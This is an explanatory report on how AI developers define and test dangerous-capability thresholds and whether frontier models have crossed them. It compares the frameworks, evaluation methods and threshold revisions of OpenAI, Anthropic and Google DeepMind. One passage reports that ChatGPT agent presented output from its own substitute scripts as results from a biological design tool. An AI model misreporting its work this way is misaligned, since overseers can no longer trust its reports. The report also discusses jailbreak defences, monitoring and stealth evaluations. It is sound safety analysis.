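# Whether Frontier AI Models Have Begun Crossing Dangerous-Capability Thresholds

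## Dangerous-capability thresholds and how models are tested against them

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which an AI model without extra safeguards could materially raise the risk of severe harm. Each company that builds frontier models, the most advanced AI models, sets thresholds for its own models and publishes them in a safety framework, which also specifies the safeguards each threshold requires. Most thresholds concern help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research.

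Until recently, models were well below the thresholds. OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company's most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI had rated its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest level for cybersecurity and one level lower for biology and for AI self-improvement.

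Ratings like these don't settle whether models have in fact crossed the thresholds, or what follows if they have. A model past a threshold might already be dangerous, through misuse, theft or its own actions. Or it might matter mainly because people can use it to study the risks of later models.

### Why developers set thresholds in advance

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI introduced its risk framework late that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

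Developers have reason to set thresholds early because they don't specify a model's abilities one by one. They train the model on a great deal of data and then test it to find out what it can do, so an ability that would help someone make a weapon can emerge along with the abilities customers pay for. By then the developer has spent the money and has a strong incentive to release the model. A threshold set beforehand is harder to change, or at least harder to change quietly.

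Developers also had very little experience to go on. In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, OpenAI called the empirical understanding of catastrophic risk "nascent" and announced a dedicated team, Preparedness, to keep its assessments up to date. OpenAI accepts in its framework that safeguards may have to be in place before a harm has ever happened, when there is no record to learn from. Such safeguards take time to build. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the pressure of a public goal among the policy's past successes, describing it as a "forcing function" for work that commercial priorities might otherwise crowd out.

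The original commitments were voluntary and had an if-then form. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could deploy a model whose abilities were far enough below the thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold if the stronger safeguards were in place and a further assessment had found no need for more. California and the European Union have since introduced rules on the same subject, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit them.

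### The parts of a safety framework

The frameworks link the same parts in the same order, and OpenAI's treatment of biology makes a convenient example.

Developers start with a threat model, which is a path to severe harm. In one threat model, a person with basic technical training sets out to make a known biological weapon and works through five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a danger closely only if the path to it is plausible and measurable, the harm is severe, nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and the damage would be immediate or irreversible. Political persuasion did not meet these criteria, so OpenAI handles it outside the framework.

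The next step is to identify the abilities a model would need for the path to harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains this step most clearly. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities a model must have to do so. In the biology case, the model would mainly need to supply know-how that an attacker lacks, such as how to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. Because the set is a minimum, finding that a model lacks these abilities is more informative than finding that it has them. A model without them should not be able to contribute much, but an attack using a model that has them would still require materials, people to do the physical work and someone who wants to carry it out.

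A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. Counterfactual assistance is help they could not have got from the tools available in 2021. The definition doesn't include a number, so OpenAI has to judge how much help is meaningful after seeing the test results.

OpenAI sets an indicative score for each automated test, which it treats as a sign that a model may have reached the threshold. Google DeepMind also sets a lower alert threshold to warn that a model is nearing the actual threshold, since models can improve between full assessments. If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google finds that it is still far from the actual one, the company may reset the alert. Developers publish much of this in a system card, the report that accompanies a model and covers its tested abilities,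 behaviour and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has one group of biology tests for the High level and another for the level above.

People decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they may consider more than its test scores. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or call for deeper tests. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations. Anthropic relies less on scores fixed beforehand because it thinks it is too early to specify in much detail which tests should be decisive. Every three to six months it publishes a written argument, which its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer must approve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents the argument on misalignment (the danger that a model acts on aims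 its developers did not intend) in eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10, 2026 filing in which Anthropic declared its threshold for automated AI research met because of what it expects from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had placed that model below the same threshold but said the assessment was uncertain.

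Safeguards are the measures that keep a capability from causing harm. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers that scan requests and answers, limit who gets access, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Anthropic first activated its stronger set of safeguards, ASL-3, in May 2025. At OpenAI's Critical level, safeguards must also cover development, since a model that capable could do damage before any customer has used it. In August 2026, when OpenAI thought that its coming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, it required stricter isolation of research work from the internet and wider automated monitoring. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses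 roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

### The levels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI applies the same two levels, High and Critical, to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind also has two kinds of level. Anthropic has four separate thresholds, and only the two on chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, are successive levels of the same risk. The table follows version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025), version 3.1 of Google's (April 2026) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's (July 2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December.

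| Developer | Level | What a model at this level could do | What the level calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm | Safeguards before release, and security during development |
| OpenAI | Critical | Open a new path to severe harm that has no ready precedent | Safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic | CB-1: known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Classifiers, access controls and security for the weights |
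| Anthropic | CB-2: novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
| Anthropic | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | A public account of abilities, monitoring and overall risk |
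| Anthropic | Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress | Much stronger security, monitoring of all critical development work, outside review |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Level | Create a risk of significant harm that falls short of severe | Safeguards in proportion to the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Create a heightened risk of severe harm | Safeguards, security for the weights, and a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) |

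OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 are early thresholds, meaning the first level in a domain that triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2 are higher thresholds. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cybersecurity.

### What the evidence can show

Thresholds for misuse are mostly based on uplift, the improvement in what a person can achieve with the model compared with the tools they already have. If 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 35 of another 100 complete it with a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The result depends on which tools the comparison group may use. OpenAI compares against the tools of 2021, Google compares against a world without generative AI, and for novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against the best AI models of 2023. With baselines this old, a new model can meet a threshold even if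 it offers little improvement over a chatbot released a few months earlier.

Most routine testing is automated, because a developer can run automated tests on every release. Their scores can be compared across models, and good tests are hard to pass from memory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes one test that uses 21 experimental results seven academics had not yet made public. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. Using these results guards well against memorised answers, but 21 is a small sample to draw conclusions from.

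Such tests usually rely on proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that stand in for harmful ones. In another test that Turner describes, the firm Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to validate the results. Success on this task is some evidence of relevant skill, but it doesn't show whether the skill carries over to a dangerous organism or a real laboratory.

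A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out the most a model can do. This effort is called elicitation, and it is easy to do badly. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. Still, testing a single attempt can greatly understate how useful a model is to an attacker who can recognise a correct answer and keep trying until one appears. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

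OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Google warns that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a capability than Google does in its tests. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does, so it can also look at how fast its own work is progressing.

Refusals also distort measurement, because a model that declines to answer scores zero even if it could have answered correctly, and someone who steals the weights may be able to remove the refusals. Developers therefore test a helpful-only version, one without refusal training. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio used a helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it calls "railfree", for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Scores from such a version measure the model's underlying ability,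 but they are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer can get from the released product.

In expert red teaming, specialists try to extract dangerous help from a model and judge what they get. They can follow up a promising answer and notice problems that no prewritten test covers. The result depends on who the testers are and how long they have, and a failed attempt does not prove that the model lacks the ability. The number of testers is a poor guide to the quality of the test. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers who spoke 45 languages between them, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. But only a few people anywhere can tell whether a plan for a biological weapon would work, and even they have to guess what a novice would make of the same answer.

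Controlled trials with people measure uplift, the help a model gives its users, more directly than any other method. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare how many succeed, so a large difference between the groups is unlikely to be luck. But trials are slow and expensive, and the developer may have a stronger model by the time the results arrive. Participants also work on proxy tasks for safety, and a small trial can miss a real effect. OpenAI includes laboratory studies of this kind in its "deep dives", the more expensive investigations it uses to check the results of automated tests.

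Outside evaluation can use any of these methods, with the advantage that someone other than the developer does the work. In assessing GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, SecureBio found no distinct step change in biological ability but found a weakness in the safeguards. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests on a test of screening evasion. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The model had also refused every request when the full production safeguards were on.

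Outside evaluators work within the time and access the developer grants. SecureBio got access on October 26, received the updated launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. OpenAI brings in third parties when it judges deeper testing warranted and feasible. Anthropic requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one. It calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures for it exist.

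## What it means to say that a model has crossed a threshold

Once it has the test results and outside reports, a developer has to state where its model stands relative to the threshold. People loosely summarize at least four different verdicts as "the model crossed the threshold," but in three of them the developer does not conclude that it did.

The mildest verdict is that a model has passed an alert threshold, which is mostly a warning that it may soon reach a critical level of capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, but the company investigated further and concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

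A developer can also conclude that it cannot rule out a crossing, meaning that it can no longer show the model is below the threshold but cannot show the model has crossed it. Anthropic took this position on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

When a developer treats a model as having crossed a threshold, it applies the safeguards for that threshold but leaves open whether the model has actually crossed it. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

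Finally, a developer can find that a model has crossed a threshold, meaning that it meets the threshold's definition. The main example is OpenAI's Astra, whose status at the Critical level for cybersecurity OpenAI changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in September 2026. Such claims still need careful wording, because a declaration can be based on expectations about future models, as Anthropic's was for automated research in November 2026.

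These verdicts overlap because developers link them in their frameworks. Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below a threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a similar rule, under which the company labels a model as being at a critical level, and applies safeguards accordingly, if it cannot rule out that the model is at that level. A verdict of "cannot rule out" therefore leads almost automatically to "treat as", and someone who sees only the safeguards can't tell which verdict led to them.

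A developer can also test a model at length without determining whether it has crossed a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) noted that Anthropic reported detailed cybersecurity results, including 58 challenges in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. But Anthropic had no formal cybersecurity threshold to compare these results against.

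### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

The relevant threshold for Claude Opus 4 was what Anthropic then called CBRN-3, which was close to today's CB-1 but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic gave an undergraduate science degree as an example of what it meant by basic technical training. Models below the threshold ran under a baseline called ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and guarding the weights against opportunistic theft.

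Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was sufficiently far below the threshold. But that model had improved on some tasks related to weaponisation, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic expected future models to approach or cross the threshold. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put the stronger ASL-3 safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections working before they became necessary, and it expected that this would take practice.

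Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports on tests of Opus 4 that included bioweapons knowledge questions, long virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, expert red teaming and an uplift trial on acquiring weapons. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks. It did better on tasks about acquiring viruses and at using tools, and its behaviour in sessions with expert red teamers was more concerning. Some outside red teamers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic assessed at the same time, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold.

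Most of these results compare Opus 4 with earlier models. They show that it was better than Sonnet 3.7 at work resembling some of the steps towards a weapon, but not how much further a science graduate would get with it. The outside red teamers' remark carries some weight because they had tested earlier models too, but it is an expert impression, and nobody can convert it into an amount of uplift.

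Anthropic left open whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It wrote that such tests are inherently difficult, and that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Its threat model suggests one reason. After consulting biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, Anthropic concluded that making these weapons takes a great deal of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently involves one or more bottleneck steps. Most of a model's help would come over long periods and repeated exchanges, which a short test can't reproduce. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, and said it might go back to ASL-2 if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

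Anthropic based its ASL-3 safeguards on the same threat model. An attacker who needs prolonged help has to get past them repeatedly, so Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably defeat the safeguards. It did not try to stop people from extracting single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

The main defence was a set of language-model classifiers that blocked a narrow class of harmful material. Anthropic sorted uses into those that were prohibited, those that were permissible but related to the threat model, and those that were clearly permissible. It then generated artificial prompts and answers of each kind and trained the classifiers to block the harmful exchanges and let the others through. Slower monitoring systems reviewed conversations afterwards. A bug bounty paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, and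 Anthropic worked with specialist firms to watch public forums and black markets for new ones. If a jailbreak surfaced, the company planned to generate many similar examples and train a classifier on them within days to weeks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate work.

Testers still found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic identified remedies for them. At launch, the classifiers dealt only with biological weapons, although the threshold was broader.

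Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights. A less common measure limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The weights take up a lot of space, so a low limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. If the weights took up, say, one terabyte, and a thief could send out no more than one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm, copying them would take more than 11 days.

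### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI faced a similar problem with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as High in biology. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the company's definition of High.

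The test results were mixed. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, and every model tested, including GPT-4o from 2024, beat the human average of 40%. On questions about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people rarely write down, every model beat the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus score (80%).

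A third test had 108 questions about laboratory protocols that contained serious errors. The agent scored higher than any earlier model but below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. OpenAI had previously reported 43% for o3, its earlier reasoning model, just above that median. o3's score fell after OpenAI did more to exclude contamination, which occurs when a model that can browse finds the answers online instead of working them out. When scores are this close to the human baseline, a change in how the developer excludes contamination can move a model from one side of the baseline to the other.

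The clearest gain was in finding and combining published information. SecureBio gave the agent ten extremely hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions is a small sample, and SecureBio had chosen ones that o3 usually got wrong, which favours the agent. On 15 hard virology questions chosen the same way, the agent also failed, as o3 had. Two virologists who spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent found that it could handle several parts of a complex request at once, from background knowledge to protocols. But when it could not get a biological design tool to run, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the tool.

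OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the model. They thought it could substantially help people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students, by condensing days of research into minutes. Novices would still need practical skills and judgement, and the experts worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice. The model also got details wrong in ways that could set back a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. OpenAI's definition of High concerns novices, but the experts' strongest evidence was about people with laboratory experience.

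OpenAI justified its decision by looking at the whole series of models. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and each new one was only slightly better than the last. No single improvement looked like a crossing, but enough of them can add up to one, so a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor could cross a threshold without noticing. This is a good reason to pick a point and act, but a much weaker reason to think that ChatGPT agent was the model that crossed, because the same argument would have applied to the model before it or the one after.

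OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* announced the same treatment for gpt-5-thinking. The *GPT-5.6 August Update*, from 2026, still described OpenAI as "treating" its new releases as High in biology and cybersecurity.

Outsiders disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised the High classification as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies call for. Another review, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had put the security controls for High in place. It added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

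### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's framework has distinguished between a warning and a crossing since its first version, in which the company promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2024). In November 2025, it assessed Gemini 3 Pro and found that the model had not reached a critical level in any domain.

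| Domain | What the tests of Gemini 3 Pro found | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate and occasionally usable information, generally too incomplete to help attackers much | Not passed | Not reached |
| Cybersecurity | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, and none of 13 in a newer set from start to finish | Passed | Not reached |
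| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | More effective than a baseline without generative AI, but no significant gain over earlier models | Not passed | Not reached |
| AI research | Better than Gemini 2.5 models, with a total score still well below the alert threshold | Not passed | Not reached |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Solved 3 of 11 challenges on awareness of its own situation and 1 of 4 on stealth | None given | Not reached |

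The cybersecurity result is the most informative. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of the older challenges but left many of the newer ones unsolved. Google DeepMind uses these scores to judge how far a model would lower the cost of real attacks. For comparison, it worked with specialists to study more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and estimate what each phase had cost the attackers. A model reaches the critical level only if its help with such attacks would lead to severe additional harm.

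In biology, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, from August 2025, passed the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that it had reached the critical level. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. In September 2025 the company revised its framework to consider expected real-world harm more directly and to focus less on capability in isolation. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not pass even the alert threshold.

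Yet Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a set of questions about cloning DNA, and its virology score was not significantly different. Google DeepMind had changed the standard it used to judge the models. The new standard may well be better, since the thresholds are supposed to be about harm, but anyone who followed only the headline verdicts would think the models had become less capable.

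In 2026, Google DeepMind continued to report that models had passed alert thresholds without reaching critical levels. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' published terms, records this result for Gemini 3.1 Pro in cybersecurity. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (July 2026), Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that the company had not yet reached a critical level and that, without appropriate safeguards, it would not launch a model that was reaching one.

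Repeated alerts without a crossing could mean that the warning system is working, since alerts are supposed to come early, or that the company keeps moving the threshold. The 13 challenges that Gemini 3 Pro failed to complete count in Google DeepMind's favour, because they are specific tasks that a more dangerous model might complete.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that in April 2026 the company added an intermediate step, the Tracked Capability Levels, below the critical ones. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, from October 2026, applies these levels to weapons and to loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop a model. The company found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, but it did find that AI was automating some components of the work, with people still involved.

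### From active safeguards to a crossed threshold

By the end of 2025, all three companies had extra safeguards on some of their models, and none had reached a finding that the model in question had crossed. It is still tempting to reason backwards from the safeguards to the capability. That inference needs four premises:

1. The developer has applied the safeguards that its framework requires for models past the threshold.
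2. It applied them because of what this particular model can do.
3. It would apply them only to a model that it believed had crossed.
4. The developer's belief about the model is correct.

If all four premises hold, the model has crossed the threshold. Premise 1 is often the easiest to accept, although the doubts about OpenAI's security controls show that outsiders can't always check it. Premise 2 is doubtful for Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic had already decided to use stronger safeguards on its next leading model, whether or not it had shown them to be necessary. Their activation by itself is therefore little evidence of how Opus 4 did on the tests.

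Premise 4 depends on how well the tests measure the danger. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. One problem is that the tests arguably miss physical bottlenecks, the main reason many sceptics doubt the danger.

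But the inference fails at premise 3 even if the tests are perfect. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Suppose that safeguards cost a developer 1 unit, and that they prevent a loss of 20 units if the model has the dangerous capability and nothing if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability. On average, the safeguards then save 20p units, so they are worth applying if

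20p > 1, that is, if p > 1/20 = 5%.

A developer that puts the probability at 6% will act the same way as one that puts it at 95%, so an outsider can infer only that the developer's estimate is above 5% from the activation.

The outsider learns very little from this. If they had initially thought every value from 0 to 100% equally likely for the developer's estimate, their average guess would rise from 50% to 52.5%. They would learn far more if the developer left the safeguards off, because its estimate would then have to be below 5%.

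The cut-off also depends on factors unrelated to the model. Anthropic, for example, wanted practice in running its safeguards. If that practice were worth half a unit, the net cost would fall to half a unit and the cut-off to 2.5%. If we leave out the value of practice and assume the safeguards would prevent only half of the loss, the cut-off would rise to 10%. Real costs and losses are much harder to estimate. But whenever the possible loss is far larger than the cost, a developer should act on a fairly small probability.

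No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a sceptic could object that a cautious developer can always say it cannot rule one out, and might eventually say so about every model, even harmless ones. On this view, a developer's precautions are weak evidence about what its models can do, and "cannot rule out" mainly describes the developer's state of mind.

But developers used to be able to rule the danger out. Anthropic had done so for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold in the same month that it declined to clear Opus 4. The company applied the same threshold to all three models, and Opus 4 did clearly better on key tests, so losing the ability to rule the danger out was itself a finding about the model. Epoch AI similarly thinks that the tests reveal only a limited amount but do make the risk plausible, and that Anthropic was therefore largely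 justified in activating ASL-3.

How strongly the finding suggests that a model is dangerous depends on how often harmless models also fail to get a clean result. To continue the example, imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have the dangerous capability. With good tests, the developer cannot clear 95 of those 100, but it also cannot clear 180 of the 900 harmless ones. About 35% of the models it cannot clear (95 out of 275) are therefore dangerous. Now suppose the tests have become too easy for modern models, and the developer cannot clear 720 of the 900 harmless ones. The share falls to about 12% (95 out of 815). Both figures are above 5%, so the developer should apply the safeguards either way, but an outsider has much more reason to worry in the first case.

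Opus 4 looks more like the first case, since Anthropic could still tell it apart from Sonnet 4. Even so, further work can again show clearly that a model has not crossed the threshold, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. ChatGPT agent is closer to the second case. Even GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never treated as High, beat the human average on the virology questions, so a high score on them could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

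## How thresholds differ between developers and change over time

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each judge their own models by their own definitions of dangerous-capability thresholds. The definitions cover different dangers, require different levels of capability and change from year to year. A model that has crossed a threshold at one company might not have crossed it under another company's definition, or under the same company's definition from the year before.

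### The same ability under three frameworks

Developers' thresholds differ most in cybersecurity. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, meaning that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's policy has no formal threshold for cybersecurity, so an Anthropic model with the same capabilities would not have crossed one.

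One likely reason is that the companies disagree about how bad a harm must be to warrant a threshold. A large cyberattack could plausibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is enough for OpenAI's framework. Anthropic reserves its policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but finds it odd to leave them out. Anthropic can take the danger seriously without a threshold, but it will then never announce a crossing, so outsiders can't be reassured by the lack of an announcement.

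The next table applies the three sets of definitions to four hypothetical models.

| What the model can do | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself | Critical | No threshold | Critical level, if its help with attacks would lead to severe additional harm |
| Enable a world-leading specialist to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, but not replace the specialist | Critical | Short of CB-2 | Depends on whether groups with modest resources could use it to cause severe harm |
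| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Outside the framework | No threshold | Critical level, if severe harm would follow |
| Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | High | Threshold not met, unless AI progress also doubles | Depends on how much it accelerates AI development |

Two companies moved in opposite directions on persuasion within five months. OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025, reasoning that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. In September, Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents the addition as a way to apply the company's earlier research on manipulation.

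Developers also set different thresholds for AI research. A doubling of AI progress can be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. In November 2026, Anthropic declared its research threshold met, while OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra only High for self-improvement. Because the thresholds differ, this doesn't show that Anthropic's models were further ahead.

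### What the developers rewrote

All three companies have also changed their own definitions.

| Revision | Earlier wording | Later wording | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Levels included low and medium; tracked categories included persuasion, model autonomy and nuclear weapons | Only High and Critical; tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Low and medium played no practical role; the dropped categories did not meet its criteria |
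| Anthropic's version 3, February 2026 | A commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Plans for the company, plus industry-wide recommendations it "cannot commit to following" alone | If a careful developer pauses, less careful ones may set the pace |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Safeguards tied mainly to critical levels, for "severe" harm | Tracked levels added below them, for "significant" harm | To spot less extreme risks sooner |
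| Anthropic on novel weapons, May 2026 | AI that can "significantly help" threat actors | AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise | To follow the threat of concern more closely |
| Anthropic on automated research, February to July 2026 | AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | AI that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress that seems likely to accelerate further | To capture the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" |

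Version 3 of Anthropic's policy also changed how much a threshold matters. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model assessed under the new version. *Section 2*, a summary of part of its system card, describes less emphasis on ruling a capability in or out and more on the overall level of risk. Anthropic said the competitive situation it feared had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

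### Whether the lines moved as models approached them

Critics suspect developers of changing a threshold when a model gets close to it. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will modify the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below it.

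The best evidence for the charge is Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 4.6. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3 replaced the threshold with a much more demanding one. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic judged the same model to be "far from" able to fully automate the research covered by the new threshold. The model was further below the threshold only because Anthropic had raised it.

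If Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to describe the most relevant misalignment risks and how it had reduced them. In its defence, the company published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. In November it also declared the harder threshold met, which you wouldn't expect from a company that changes a threshold whenever a model gets near it.

The later changes to the research threshold mostly ruled out easier ways of meeting it. In April, Anthropic said that the threshold meant a doubling of AI progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July, it addressed the case where AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose an index of AI ability used to rise by 10 points a year. Other sources of progress then slow, so that the index would rise by only 5 points a year without AI tools but still rises by 10 with them. AI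 has doubled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise be, but Anthropic would not count this as a crossing, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. That is reasonable if the worry is runaway progress, but it also means that AI could account for half of all progress without meeting this part of the threshold.

The novel-weapons threshold followed a similar course. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups trying to make such weapons. In May, it changed the threshold's wording. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by the August Risk Report, Anthropic thought its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. "Significant uplift" is very close to the February wording, "significantly help", so Anthropic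 would have struggled to show that its August models fell below the earlier threshold.

The revision also tightened the threshold in one respect. The February threat model covered weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the current policy covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model now has to contribute more to cross the threshold, but the weapon can be less destructive. There is a good argument for the new test, because a model that speeds up a literature search could help significantly without removing the main barrier, which is the shortage of people who can do the work. Mowshowitz accepts replacing experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

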